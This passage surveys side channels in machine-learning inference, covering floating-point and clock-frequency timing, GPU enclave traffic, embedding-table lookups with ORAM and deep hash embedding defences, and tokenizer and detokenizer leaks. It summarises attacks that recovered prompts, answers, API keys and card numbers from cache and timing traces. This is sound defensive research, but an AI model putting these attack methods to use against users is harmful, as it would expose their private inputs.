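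A program can also avoid floating-point arithmetic. Andrysco and colleagues wrote a fixed-point library, which represents fractions using integers. Its additions take 15 cycles and its multiplications take 43. For neural networks, Vipat lists quantization as a mitigation. Quantization stores weights and activations as small integers, and many services already use it to save memory and time.

The flags may not remove every timing difference. Kohlbrenner and Shacham (2017), in *On the effectiveness of mitigations against floating-point timing channels*, found other groups of values that take more or less time to process on some processors, and the effects varied by processor. They concluded that floating-point timing is too variable for code whose timing must not reveal secrets.

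Researchers have recovered inputs as well as weights on very small processors. *Leaky Nets* (2021) examined the ATmega328P, an 8-bit microcontroller on which the time a floating-point multiplication takes depends on the digits of both operands. Gongye and colleagues describe a 2019 attack that recovered input images from a microcontroller that multiplied by zero faster than by other numbers, but they note that this timing model does not fit general-purpose processors or GPUs.

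### Values that change the clock frequency

Even if every instruction takes a fixed number of cycles, the cycles themselves can become longer. A chip uses energy when its wires switch between 0 and 1, and its dynamic power is approximately

$$P \approx \alpha\, C V^2 f,$$

where $C$ is the circuit's capacitance, $V$ the voltage and $\alpha$ the share of the circuit that switches in each cycle. Numbers with very different bit patterns cause more switching than similar ones, so $\alpha$ depends on the data. If the chip is at its power limit, a higher $\alpha$ forces it to lower $f$. A program of 3 billion cycles takes 1 second at 3 GHz and 1.01 seconds at 2.97 GHz.

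Hertzbleed, a 2022 attack, exploited this on Intel and AMD processors. It let a remote observer learn about power consumption by timing the program, without measuring equipment. *Hot Pixels* (2023), a study of GPUs and Arm chips, cites work that extracted keys from constant-time implementations of two ciphers on Intel processors. Neither Intel nor AMD planned a microcode fix for Hertzbleed.

A processor adjusts its clock over milliseconds, which is millions of cycles, so an observer of the clock frequency sees only an average over many operations. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025), a survey, calls this coarse granularity an obstacle to exploiting the attack. The results these two papers describe concern keys and other secrets, and no one appears to have used the clock frequency to recover an inference input.

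On GPUs, the effect on matrix multiplication can be large. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, came across it by accident. They were comparing two ways of sending tokens to experts, and one seemed to make the experts' matrix multiplications faster. In fact, the two programs had different numbers in their weight matrices. Tao and colleagues then timed two operations on an NVIDIA B300, changing only the weight values. One was a single large multiplication, and the other a grouped multiplication, which handles several experts in one call. The median times in milliseconds were:

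| Weight values | Grouped multiplication | Single multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Random, normal distribution | 31.06 | 24.72 |
| Random, uniform distribution | 31.68 | 25.83 |
| Random sign, fixed magnitude | 25.98 | 24.16 |
| All the same | 20.61 | 24.35 |
| All zero | 18.90 | 19.42 |

All-zero weights cut the time of the grouped multiplication by 39%. No real model has such weights, so the difference between the two random distributions, 2% and 4%, is probably a better guide to how much realistic data can change the time. That difference is itself uncertain, because Tao and colleagues timed only five calls per case in a single run. They also varied only the weights, which are the same for every user of a service, and did not test whether activations have the same effect.

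The power limit is a plausible cause. In a separate stress test, a B300 at its power limit lowered its median clock speed from 1,174 to 960 MHz, and throughput fell with it. Tao and colleagues did not record power or clock speed in the weight experiment, so they draw no conclusion about the cause.

Older measurements fit this explanation. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022) found in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* that the values in a matrix could change the power draw of an NVIDIA A100 by up to 67%. Random matrices drew more power than constant ones but ran only about 4% slower. Tao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gregersen and others in which power varied by almost 40% on an A100 while running times stayed the same to within microseconds. Gregersen's group had chosen a matrix size that kept the GPU below its power limit. This suggests that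 locking the clock at a speed low enough to stay below the limit would remove most of the timing difference, but would also slow inference.

Power draw can reveal an input to someone who can measure it. *Remote Power Side-Channel Attacks on BNN Accelerators in FPGAs* (2021) estimated the voltage inside a reconfigurable chip while it ran a small network, and used those estimates to recover images of handwritten digits. The recovered images had a correlation of up to 75% with the originals.

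### What chip makers promise about instruction timing

The third constant-time rule forbids instructions whose duration depends on secret operands, so programmers need to know which instructions those are. For a long time they relied on documentation and their own measurements, neither of which guaranteed how long instructions would take on the next generation of processors.

Intel's *Data Operand Independent Timing Instruction Set Architecture (ISA) Guidance* (2022) introduced a list of instructions whose timing does not depend on the data they process, and a processor mode that enforces this. On processors from Ice Lake (2019) onwards, the guarantee holds only while the mode is on. Code that was constant-time on older chips may therefore need the operating system to enable the mode.

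Arm's equivalent is a single bit, DIT, that software can set. According to Arm's *DIT, Data Independent Timing* (2024), setting it has these effects:

- The time of every load and store is independent of the value it reads or writes.
- Certain data-processing instructions take a time that is independent of the values in their registers.
- The response of certain instructions to an interrupt is also independent of those values, which matters if a malicious host interrupts the program to time it.

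Arm does not guarantee data-independent timing when the bit is off, though it considers it likely that many of these instructions still have it. Biesheuvel (2022), proposing a patch to turn the bit on inside the Linux kernel, describes it as directing the processor to avoid optimisations that could make execution time depend on data.

Both vendors designed these guarantees for cryptography, which mostly works on integers. Their lists include many integer vector instructions, but floating-point addition and multiplication do not appear to be on either list. A quantized network can therefore get much more protection from these modes than one that computes in floating point. Quantized language models often still compute softmax and normalisation in floating point, so a developer would have to protect those steps separately.

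Neither mode fixes the clock frequency, so Hertzbleed still applies. Both are also features of CPUs, and most large models run on GPUs.

### What the host can see of a confidential GPU

A confidential GPU keeps its memory inside the trust boundary. The memory chips sit in the same package as the processor, so there is no exposed memory bus to tap, and the hardware blocks the host's software from reading that memory. If this boundary holds, the host cannot see which weights or activations the GPU reads, so the model's access pattern on the GPU needs no further protection from the host.

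The host does see the traffic between the GPU and the rest of the machine. Hunt, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Telekine*, identify several sources of information:

- Data enters and leaves through memory outside the boundary. Encryption hides the contents of these transfers, but not their size, direction or timing.
- The CPU starts each GPU program, called a kernel, by placing a command in a queue, and the host can detect when the queue changes.
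- The GPU normally sends an interrupt when a kernel finishes, so the host can work out how long the kernel ran.

Each kernel corresponds roughly to one layer of the network, so the host can time each layer separately and learn much more than it could from the total running time.

Hunt and colleagues also list conditions the GPU itself must meet. It must not run two customers' programs at the same time, since they could observe each other through shared caches. It must also turn off its performance counters and disable unified memory, which lets the CPU supply GPU memory pages on demand and so shows the host which pages the GPU uses.

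There is less evidence for the boundary than its wide acceptance suggests. No one had built or deployed a GPU TEE when Hunt and colleagues wrote, so they took its properties from published designs and simulated the overhead of its encryption. NVIDIA has since shipped confidential GPUs, but OTRO, the 2026 system by Lee and colleagues, still assumes that on-package memory is secret. The argument for this assumption is based on the hardware's design, and neither paper tests whether memory accesses leak in some other way.

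### Telekine's attack on GPU enclaves

Hunt and colleagues showed that kernel durations alone can reveal information about an encrypted image. They ran ResNet-50, a standard image network, on an AMD GPU, recorded when each kernel finished, and trained a classifier to predict the image's class from those times. An attacker could train the classifier on their own images, without access to the victim's.

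The classifier identified the correct class 78% of the time with two classes, 55% with three and 42% with four. With 30 classes, it was still more than 1.9 times as accurate as random guessing. Predicting the class from the total running time, by contrast, was hardly more accurate than guessing.

Processing several images together did not hide the class. In tests with four classes and batches of 32 images, the classifier identified a batch's main class 65.4% of the time when all the images belonged to it and 41% of the time when only 60% did. A larger batch requires more operations, which amplifies the timing signal, and it also averages out unusual images.

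Hunt and colleagues suspect that multiplying by zero takes a different amount of time on this GPU. That would contradict Gongye and colleagues' view that such shortcuts exist only on microcontrollers. Their evidence is indirect: the classifier did little better than chance when they set all the network's weights to zero, so that every multiplication involved a zero regardless of the image. In preliminary tests, the attack was much weaker on NVIDIA GPUs.

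### Telekine's fixed-rate message streams

Telekine does not try to make kernels take equal time. It prevents the host from finding out how long they took. The application runs on the user's own computer and sends its commands over the network to the GPU in the cloud. The cloud machine's CPU merely passes on encrypted messages, as if it were part of the network. The system works as follows:

1. A library on the user's computer reduces all the application's requests to two types, kernel launches and data copies.
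2. It pads every launch to 320 bytes and splits or pads every copy to a fixed size.
3. It sends both on a fixed timetable. For image networks, this was 512 launches every 15 milliseconds and 1 MB in each direction every 30 milliseconds. If there is nothing to send, it sends launches that do nothing and copies of dummy data.
4. The GPU accepts launches at this pace even if it is busy, and stores the real ones until it can run them.
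5. When a result is ready, the GPU writes it to a buffer with a tag. The user's computer fetches a buffer at every scheduled time and checks the tag, so the host sees the same traffic whether or not the result has arrived.

Telekine sends kernel launches and copies in separate streams, and its copies never wait. In an ordinary GPU program, copying a result has to wait for the kernel that produces it, so an observer could tell from the time of the copy when the kernel finished. Telekine instead runs a small extra kernel on the GPU that waits for the right tag before it lets the computation continue.

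Because the timetable runs constantly, an idle connection uses as much bandwidth as a busy one, 533 megabits per second in the tests. For inference, the delay depends strongly on the batch size. These are the times for ResNet-50 over a simulated network with a round trip of 10 milliseconds, compared with an unprotected server:

| Images per batch | Unprotected (ms) | Telekine (ms) | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
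| 1 | 20 | 273 | 13.7 times |
| 8 | 42 | 270 | 6.4 times |
| 64 | 233 | 389 | 1.67 times |
| 256 | 988 | 1,195 | 1.21 times |

Over a real internet connection between Austin and Dallas, a batch of 64 took 481 milliseconds with protection and 462 without it. The difference was small because the slower link also delayed the unprotected server. In the simulated setting, training three image networks took 10% to 22% longer with protection. When the round trip was 50 milliseconds, training ResNet-50 took 62% longer.

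For small batches, almost all the delay comes from waiting for scheduled messages. Each request takes at least about 200 milliseconds, however little work it needs. That is tolerable for one image, but a language model that had to contact the user's computer after every token would incur the delay hundreds of times per answer. A trusted program next to the GPU could use a faster schedule. Hunt and colleagues considered using a CPU enclave for this but rejected it because enclaves at the time did not protect against side channels.

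The timetable must not depend on the input, but it can reveal the kind of workload, since image networks and graph algorithms used different timetables. Hunt and colleagues let the application decide whether to hide the total running time. They acknowledge a possible remaining leak, because kernels in the two streams share a GPU and a heavy computation could delay a scheduled copy. They did not observe this in their benchmarks.

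### Checking the compiled program

None of these defences helps if the compiler introduces a secret-dependent branch, as Clang did with Pornin's masked selection and GCC did with ReLU. A check therefore has to cover the machine code that will run.

A common way to find branches and addresses that depend on secrets is to run the program under a memory checker such as Valgrind, with the secrets marked as undefined, so that the checker reports them. Another is to record traces for many inputs and compare them, as Grover and colleagues did. Both methods cover only the code that the test executes, and neither detects a multiplication that takes longer for certain values.

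Formal verification can cover all inputs, but usually only for small pieces of code. Jhala, Lerner and Shacham (2019), in *Data-Dependent Instruction Timing Channels*, describe CTFP, a tool that rewrites floating-point code to avoid known timing differences. They used an automated solver to prove the rewritten operations correct and secure. Such a proof depends on a model of which operands are slow, and Kohlbrenner and Shacham's measurements show that the slow operands vary between processors.

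A tester can also measure time directly. *Efficient Detection and Quantification of Timing Leaks with Neural Networks* (2019) trains a neural network to predict a program's running time. If the public inputs are not enough to predict it accurately, the secret inputs must be affecting it. The measurements include the effect of slow instructions and require no model of the processor, but the result applies only to the machine the tester used.

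Machine learning libraries are difficult to check by any of these methods because they are very large and choose between several versions of the same operation while running. Hunt and colleagues found that parts of MXNet, the framework they used, time different GPU kernels on the available hardware and pick the fastest. The version a tester has checked may not be the one that runs in the cloud. Hunt and colleagues fixed the choice in advance to make their comparisons fair, and a service that wanted a verified program would have to do the same. Source-level analysis of NVIDIA's GPUs was also impractical because NVIDIA officially supported only closed-source drivers and runtime software at the time.

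When a complete proof isn't feasible, developers can still estimate how much a running system leaks. *SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, 2025) provides an open-source toolkit for doing this on AMD's confidential virtual machines. Acting as a malicious host, the toolkit records which pages and cache lines the guest accesses, and it can also record performance counters and changes in encrypted memory. It then applies statistical tests and machine learning models to try to infer the secret from these traces.

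Zhang and colleagues measure success by the attacker's advantage, which is the probability that the attacker guesses the secret correctly minus the probability that the best guess from prior knowledge alone is correct. Subtracting this baseline avoids counting an easily guessed secret as a leak. For example, Telekine's two-class attack was right 78% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss, so its advantage was 0.28. The attack on ReLU branches in MNIST was right 97% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing among ten digits, so its advantage was about 0.87.

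Zhang and colleagues applied the toolkit to private database lookups, the collection of common entries from many users' devices, and custom queries written by third parties. They found that even a constant-time ORAM could leak on AMD's machines, because the host can see when encrypted memory changes. A malicious query could also secretly send data to the host at 497 kilobits per second. AMD plans to hide ciphertext from the host on its Zen 5 processors, but in December 2025 the Linux hypervisor KVM did not yet support this.

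None of the three workloads was a neural network, so the toolkit's results do not show how much information inference leaks on these machines. A low measured advantage would not prove that a system is safe either, because a better classifier might extract more information from the same traces.

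## How can embedding-table lookups be hidden?

An embedding layer could be as regular as the dense layers described above. In principle, it represents token $t$ as a list $x$ with a 1 in position $t$ and zeros everywhere else, then multiplies that list by the embedding table $W$. The zeros remove every row but one:

$$E = \sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j W_j = W_t$$

Programs therefore skip the multiplication and read row $t$ directly. This saves nearly all the work, but the address now depends only on the token. An observer who sees which rows are read can identify the tokens from the layout of the model file, which is public for most open models, whereas interpreting ReLU branches requires a trained classifier.

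A language model has one embedding table. Lookups in it leak the model's answers as well as its prompts, because the model looks up each new token before producing the next. Recommendation models, which predict, for example, whether a user will click on an advertisement, typically have tens to hundreds of tables, one for each category of information about the user or the item. In one public advertising dataset, the table for gender has two rows, so the address of the row being read reveals the user's gender.

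### Recovering text from embedding rows

Two 2025 studies recovered text from language models running on ordinary computers. Both used an unprivileged program on the same machine that shared the model file in memory with the process running the model. If a row of the embedding table loaded quickly for this program, the model had probably just used it.

*Spill The Beans* (Adiletta and Sunar, 2025) tested llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, on an Intel processor with an NVIDIA GPU. The model reads so much other data that a row stays in the cache only briefly, so the observer could watch only a few hundred of the 128,000 rows effectively. That was enough to recover 80% to 90% of an API key from a single answer, because a key made of hexadecimal digits uses relatively few distinct tokens. Recovering the whole key took 9 to 66 exchanges, depending on how many rows the observer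 watched. From a single answer in plain English, the observer recovered about 40% of the tokens. These probably carried much less than 40% of the meaning, because the watched rows belonged to the most frequent words, such as "the" and "and".

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Said*, monitored the whole vocabulary and used fine-tuned language models to correct the errors. They tested five models with 3 to 10 billion parameters. Measured by edit distance, the recovered answers were on average 94.8% similar to the originals, and the recovered prompts 82.7%. Prompts are harder to recover because the model looks up all their tokens at nearly the same time, which scrambles the order. For prompts of about 180 to 210 tokens, the similarity fell to 32–34%.

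Gao and colleagues also report that recovered prompts were 98.0% similar to the originals in meaning, but this measure is lenient. In a separate test, a prompt guessed from the recovered answer alone still scored 91.5%.

The attack worked on all ten frameworks tested when the model ran on the CPU, and on nine when it used a GPU. Those nine keep the embedding lookup on the CPU even when the GPU does everything else. The exception, Hugging Face Transformers, performed the lookup on the GPU, where a CPU cache attack cannot observe it. Both this study and Adiletta and Sunar's used llama.cpp, which does the lookup on the CPU by default. That is a simpler explanation for Adiletta and Sunar's results than the one they suspected, which was that memory shared between the CPU and GPU had exposed lookups on the GPU.

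Preventing other programs from sharing the model file would block both attacks. In llama.cpp, this made loading 17% slower and used nearly 32% more memory when several copies of the model ran at once. Blocking sharing does not stop a malicious host. *Efficient Memory Side-Channel Protection for Embedding Generation in Machine Learning* (Umar, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on a 256-row table in an SGX enclave, in which an observer on another processor core identified the row the enclave read. The attack detects competition for space in the shared cache, so it needs no shared memory. The observer knew the table's physical address, as a malicious operating system would, and could send requests to the model. The demonstration covered only 25 parts of the cache and averaged ten measurements for each, so it shows that the leak exists but not how reliably an observer could exploit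 it on a busy server.

Adiletta and Sunar suggest adding random lookups as noise. But the program still reads the real row every time, so an observer who watches it process the same text repeatedly could filter out much of the noise. A stronger defence has to make the accesses independent of the token.

### Scanning the whole table

A linear scan hides which row is being looked up by reading every row of the table each time. Umar and colleagues wrote one using AVX-512 vector instructions, so each masked selection handles many numbers at once.

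GPT-2 medium, a language model with 355 million parameters, has an embedding table with 50,257 rows of 1,024 numbers. At four bytes per number, scanning the whole table for each lookup reads 206 MB instead of the 4 KB in a single row. In tests, the scan increased the time per generated token from 37 to 57 milliseconds and the prefill time for a 256-token prompt from 184 to 535 milliseconds.

This scan could probably be made more efficient. It goes through the table separately for every token, but a single pass could serve a whole prompt by comparing each row number with all the wanted indices. A dense model also reads all its other weights for every token it generates, so one more pass over the table adds relatively little. An 8-billion-parameter model with two-byte weights takes 16 GB, so scanning a one-gigabyte table for a 128,000-token vocabulary would add roughly 7% to the data it reads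 per token.

In recommendation models, scanning the tables can take far longer than running the rest of the network, because the tables can have tens of millions of rows and the rest of the network is small. In one model that Umar and colleagues tested, scanning every table increased the time for a batch of 32 requests from 2 milliseconds to 45 seconds.

### Storing the table in a tree ORAM

An ORAM hides the wanted row while reading only a small part of the table. The simplest practical design is that of Stefanov, van Dijk and colleagues (2012), in *Path ORAM*. It has three parts:

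- A binary tree holds the data in encrypted blocks, here one embedding row per block. Each node of the tree is a bucket with a fixed number of slots, often four, and dummy blocks fill the empty slots.
- The position map assigns every block to a random leaf of the tree. The block must lie somewhere on the path from the root to that leaf, unless it is in the stash.
- The stash is a small private store for blocks that do not currently fit in the tree.

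Suppose the program wants row 4,217, and the tree has eight leaves numbered 0 to 7.

1. The program looks up the row's leaf in the position map and finds leaf 5. It immediately assigns the row a new random leaf, say 2.
2. It reads every bucket on the path from the root to leaf 5 into the stash, and takes the row from there.
3. It writes the same path back with fresh encryption, moving each block from the stash as far towards the leaves as the block's own assignment allows. This step is called eviction. The paths to leaves 5 and 2 share only the root, so row 4,217 goes into the root if there is a free slot and otherwise waits in the stash.

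The observer sees the program read and rewrite the path to leaf 5. That leaf was chosen at random, and no earlier access had revealed it. The row no longer belongs to that leaf, so the next request for row 4,217 will follow an unrelated path. In a tree with $2^L$ leaves, any particular sequence of $M$ paths has probability $(1/2^L)^M$, whichever rows the program requested. The scheme hides which rows the program reads, but not how many it reads or when.

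Path ORAM fails only if its stash overflows. With five slots per bucket, Stefanov and colleagues proved that the chance that the stash holds more than $R$ blocks after any given sequence of accesses is at most $14 \times 0.6002^R$. For $R = 100$, that is less than one in $10^{21}$.

A tree with 16 levels and four slots per bucket is enough for GPT-2's vocabulary. Each lookup then reads 64 rows and writes 64 back, whereas a linear scan reads 50,257.

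### Hiding the position map

The bookkeeping offsets much of this advantage. The position map is also a table indexed by the token, so reading entry 4,217 of the map reveals as much as reading row 4,217 of the embedding table. A program running inside an enclave must therefore hide its accesses to the map too.

A linear scan can protect a small map. The program stores a larger map in a second, smaller ORAM, whose own map may go into a third, and so on until the last map is small enough to scan. Umar and colleagues packed the maps so that each was one-sixteenth the size of the one before. The overhead is high for very large memories. In *Palermo*, a design for ORAM hardware, Ye, Xia and colleagues (2024) calculate that protecting 16 GB of memory takes a 2 GB position map, and that Path ORAM turns one memory access into 576 on average.

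The stash must be protected in the same way. Path ORAM rescans the entire stash for each bucket it fills during eviction, to avoid revealing which blocks it chooses. *Circuit ORAM* (Wang, Chan and Shi, 2015) moves only the wanted block into the stash and plans the eviction in advance from a summary of where blocks may go, so it then needs only one pass through the stash. It fetches two extra paths for eviction, but it let Umar and colleagues use a stash of 10 blocks instead of 150.

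For software in an enclave, Circuit ORAM's fewer operations matter more than its extra memory traffic compared with Path ORAM. Prefill for the 256-token prompt took 251 milliseconds with Circuit ORAM, 535 with the linear scan and 3,356 with Path ORAM. An ORAM must update its records after every lookup, so it processes a prompt's tokens one at a time, while a scan can run on many threads.

### Using future accesses during training

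*LAORAM* (Rajat, Wang and Annavaram, 2021) speeds up ORAM for training, where the order of upcoming examples is known in advance. It assigns rows that will soon be needed together to the same leaf, so that reading one path fetches several of them. These groups are harder to fit back into the tree, so LAORAM uses larger buckets near the root. It ran about five times as fast as Path ORAM on a recommendation dataset and 5.4 times as fast on a language dataset.

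The gain depends on how well the groups fit. In a simulated workload with perfectly predictable accesses, Ye and colleagues found that grouping gave at most a 3.2-fold speedup, because the stash filled up and forced extra dummy accesses. Inference cannot use this kind of lookahead, because a row receives its next leaf during the current lookup, before the next user's input arrives.

### Computing the vector instead of storing it

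Deep hash embedding has no table to index. Kang, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Embed Categorical Features without Embedding Tables for Recommendation*, developed it at Google to save memory, since a table for a billion videos can take hundreds of gigabytes. It turns an identifier $s$, such as a token number, into a vector in three steps:

1. It computes about a thousand hash values $h_i(s) = ((a_i s + b_i) \bmod p_i) \bmod m$, using fixed constants that differ for each $i$. In the original experiments there were 1,024 hashes, with $m$ equal to one million.
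2. It scales the results to the range from −1 to 1. Together they act as a fingerprint of the identifier.
3. It passes the fingerprint through a small dense network, which training has taught to produce a useful vector for each identifier.

Without a security requirement, this method is hard to justify, because in a recommendation model it takes roughly 20 to 25 times as long as a plain lookup. But it performs the same operations on the same weights for every identifier, so Umar and colleagues realised that they only had to ensure the network's ReLU contained no branches to make it oblivious.

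Compilers may turn the hash step's "mod" operations into integer division, which would break the third constant-time rule. Umar and colleagues count the hash as safe because it has no secret-dependent addresses or branches, but these criteria don't cover instruction timing. The constants $p_i$ and $m$ are public, so a programmer can replace the divisions with fixed multiplications and shifts.

Unlike a scan or an ORAM, deep hash embedding also changes the model. Its network does not reproduce an existing table exactly, so developers have to train the model with it or fine-tune the model afterwards.

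### The fastest method for recommendation models

Umar and colleagues compared all these methods in an SGX enclave on an Intel Xeon server. For recommendation, they used two public Criteo datasets of ad clicks, Kaggle and Terabyte, each with 26 categorical features.

The fastest method depended on the size of the table. With 64 numbers per row, batches of 32 requests and one thread, a linear scan was fastest up to about 3,300 rows, and deep hash embedding was fastest above that. When 24 models shared the processor, the crossover rose to about 4,500 rows. Larger batches favour deep hash embedding, which can reuse its weights for every request, while additional threads favour the scan. Neither ORAM was fastest at any table size.

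A hybrid design therefore scans small tables and uses deep hash embedding for large ones. Developers train the model once with deep hash embedding for every feature. For each feature with few possible values, they then compute the vector for every value and store the vectors in a table to scan. At run time, the program chooses between the two methods using only the table size, batch size and number of threads, so the choice reveals nothing about the user.

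A "varied" version also gives smaller features a smaller hashing network. These are the results for a batch of 32 on one thread:

| Method | Kaggle, ms | Terabyte, ms | Kaggle, MB | Terabyte, MB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain lookup, unprotected | 1.58 | 2.02 | 2,063 | 11,999 |
| Linear scan | 7,971 | 44,996 | 2,063 | 11,999 |
| Path ORAM | 323 | 762 | 6,904 | 40,421 |
| Circuit ORAM | 23.9 | 39.9 | 6,904 | 40,421 |
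| Deep hash embedding, one size | 29.4 | 30.7 | 68 | 73 |
| Deep hash embedding, varied | 17.4 | 20.0 | 33 | 41 |
| Hybrid, varied | 11.9 | 17.5 | 25 | 36 |

The hybrid matched the accuracy of the original models and was about twice as fast as Circuit ORAM. With batches of 128, it was 2.6 times as fast on Kaggle and 3.1 times as fast on Terabyte. It was seven to nine times slower than the unprotected lookup, but its latency was well within the hundreds of milliseconds some commercial services allow.

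Umar and colleagues also simulated the embedding layers of a model with 788 tables, based on data released by Meta. The tables would take 910 GB, or about three times that in an ORAM, while the hybrid needed 1.2 GB. The hybrid took 560 milliseconds, compared with 1,347 for Circuit ORAM and 52 without protection. They could not train this model, so they assumed the hashing networks from the Terabyte experiment would be accurate enough.

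The protection may be incomplete outside the embedding layers. The recommendation models end with a sigmoid, which the study treats as safe because it is a fixed mathematical function. However, the study used PyTorch, and Spielman and colleagues found that PyTorch's sigmoid makes input-dependent memory accesses. A complete system would need the branch-free exponential described earlier.

### The fastest method for language models

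For GPT-2 medium, the choice is between deep hash embedding and Circuit ORAM. Umar and colleagues used 256-token prompts, 128-token answers and 16 threads. The table gives the time in milliseconds for the whole prefill and for each later token, with 1 or 12 requests in a batch:

| Method | Prefill, 1 request | Per token, 1 request | Prefill, 12 requests | Per token, 12 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
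| Plain lookup, unprotected | 184 | 37.2 | 3,114 | 118 |
| Linear scan | 535 | 57.1 | 7,982 | 140 |
| Path ORAM | 3,356 | 51.5 | 41,205 | 269 |
| Circuit ORAM | 251 | 38.6 | 3,980 | 127 |
| Deep hash embedding | 190 | 38.9 | 3,243 | 119 |

Deep hash embedding was the fastest protected method in every case except generating tokens for a single request, where Circuit ORAM was less than 1% faster. Over a complete answer, deep hash embedding added 2% to 5% to the unprotected time, while Circuit ORAM added up to 12%. A service could use deep hash embedding for the prompt and an ORAM for the answer, but the gain would be tiny.

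The model's quality fell slightly. After fine-tuning, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 15.0 with deep hash embedding and 14.6 with the original table. Umar and colleagues had to fine-tune the entire model, not just the embedding layer, to get this close.

Deep hash embedding saved memory for recommendation models, but it added 56 MB to the 1,354 MB GPT-2 model, presumably because GPT-2 also uses its embedding table to score possible next tokens and so has to keep it. The ORAM added 514 MB.

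GPT-2 medium is small by current standards, and the study did not test whether a larger model would keep its quality. The extra computation would remain modest. The hashing network grows with the square of the vector width, so the same proportions at a width of 4,096 would give about 235 million weights, or 3% of an 8-billion-parameter model. The study's measurements also start from token numbers, so they exclude the tokenizer's lookups, which the study assumes happen on the user's own device.

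## How can a language model's tokenizer be hidden?

An embedding lookup reveals token numbers, but the tokenizer that produces them works directly on the user's text. Many services tokenize prompts on the server's CPU, where a malicious host can watch the memory accesses even if the model runs on a confidential GPU.

### Byte-pair encoding, step by step

Byte-pair encoding began as a way to compress files. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to split rare words into common pieces, so that a translation model with a fixed vocabulary could handle words missing from its training data. The method starts from single characters, finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in a collection of text, joins that pair into a new symbol, and repeats. The merge table lists these joins in the order they were made.

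Sennrich and colleagues give a small example in which the text contains only "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". A dot marks the end of each word. The first four merges are:

1. r and · become r·
2. l and o become lo
3. lo and w become low
4. e and r· become er·

The word "lower" was not in the text, but these rules are enough to tokenize it. In each round, the program looks up every neighbouring pair in the merge table and joins the pair that comes first in the list:

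| Round | Symbols | Pairs found in the table | New symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | l o w e r · | l+o, r+· | r· |
| 2 | l o w e r· | l+o, e+r· | lo |
| 3 | lo w e r· | lo+w, e+r· | low |
| 4 | low e r· | e+r· | er· |
| 5 | low er· | none | stop |

The program then looks up the numbers for "low" and "er·" in a second table, the vocabulary.

"Wider" also has five letters, but only two of the same four rules apply to it, leaving w, i, d and er·. Checking every pair in every round takes 15 merge-table lookups for "lower" and 12 for "wider". The text therefore determines which addresses the program reads, which branches it takes and how many rounds it runs.

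Trying each merge rule in turn, instead of looking up pairs, would remove some of this dependence on the text. The sample code in Hugging Face's *Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization*, a page from an online course, tries every merge rule in order on every word. It reads the rules in the same order for any text, but its inner loop still branches when a rule matches. Llama 3.1 has 280,147 merge rules, so this method would be far too slow for a real service.

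Production tokenizers also use shortcuts that leak information about the text. Some first check whether a whole word is in the vocabulary, which reveals whether the word is common. Some cache how they split recent words, which reveals repetition. Lee and colleagues had to disable both shortcuts before they could protect the tokenizer. Disabling the vocabulary check did not change the tokens for any model they tested.

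### Prompts recovered from the tokenizer

*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a prompt these accesses reveal to the host of an Intel TDX machine. TDX prevents the host from changing the guest's page tables directly, but the host can still request that a range of pages be blocked and then detect when the guest next needs them. It can also test which cache lines the guest has used. TDXRay combines these observations into a record of accesses to individual cache lines.

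The tests used llama.cpp, which keeps its vocabulary in a hash map. To look up a piece of text, the program computes a bucket number from it and checks the entries in that bucket until one matches. In one example, "Hello" shares a bucket with "PAINT", so the program reads the entry for "PAINT" and then the one for "Hello". An observer who knows where the entries are in memory can tell which piece of text the program found. The observer needs the model's vocabulary but not its weights, and companies that fine-tune a public model usually keep its vocabulary.

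Failed lookups also leak information about the prompt. While splitting a prompt into tokens, llama.cpp looks up many overlapping fragments, such as "lea", "leas" and "lease" for a prompt that begins with "Please". It then looks up the final tokens in order, so the trace contains the whole prompt among the fragments. Hornetz and colleagues used a small language model, GPT-5 nano, to extract the prompt from the trace.

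The first test used 500 one-sentence questions from a public dataset, and the server tokenized each question only once. Each result was scored by edit distance, with 100% meaning a perfect copy. The second test was a search for individual secrets in 500 invented customer profiles, this time without using the language model.

| | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to the true question | 91.5% | 94.2% |
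| Questions recovered perfectly, out of 500 | 287 | 316 |
| Questions less than 50% similar, out of 500 | 26 | 14 |
| Profiles that gave up full credit card details | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Profiles that gave up the Social Security number | 90.8% | 99.8% |

These figures assume that the observer has already found the vocabulary's entries in the guest's memory. For Llama 3.2, finding them took about six hours of sending prompts and watching the result, but the observer only had to do this once, because the entries stay in place until the program restarts. The guest had a single processor core and ran a program written for the test. A busy server that tokenizes several prompts at once would probably produce a noisier trace.

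A secret, random hash function would make the layout of the tokenizer's hash table harder to predict. Hornetz and colleagues do not consider this a complete solution, because other attacks might work without knowing where every entry is. Hugging Face's tokenizer library chooses a random hash at startup, but Lee and colleagues point out that the layout then stays fixed, so an observer can still learn it by sending known prompts.

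### Answers recovered from the detokenizer

The detokenizer leaks the model's answer in much the same way. In September 2026, Weiss and colleagues tested what a desktop application could infer from the detokenizer while sharing a processor core with a local model. The application could detect only which of 64 parts of the core's cache a lookup had used, so each observation matched about 500 tokens in a 32,000-token vocabulary. A classifier identified the right token from a single lookup less than 1% of the time.

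A sequence of lookups reveals much more, because few of the possible token sequences make sensible text. Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to translate sequences of cache observations into sentences. They used a second language model to check whether each reconstructed answer meant the same as the original. By this measure, 57% to 87% of general-knowledge answers and 60% to 93% of medical ones matched, depending on the model, software and computer. Llama 3's answers were harder to reconstruct than Phi-3-mini's, probably because its vocabulary is four times as large and more tokens share each part of the cache.

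The judge was lenient, accepting one reconstruction that began with "Cyanobacteria and fungi" where the original had fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome. Most of the tests also used cache traces recorded separately for each token and then matched to existing texts. In a live test on OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on the user's own computer, the judge accepted 30% of reconstructed openings, compared with 62% in the corresponding controlled test.

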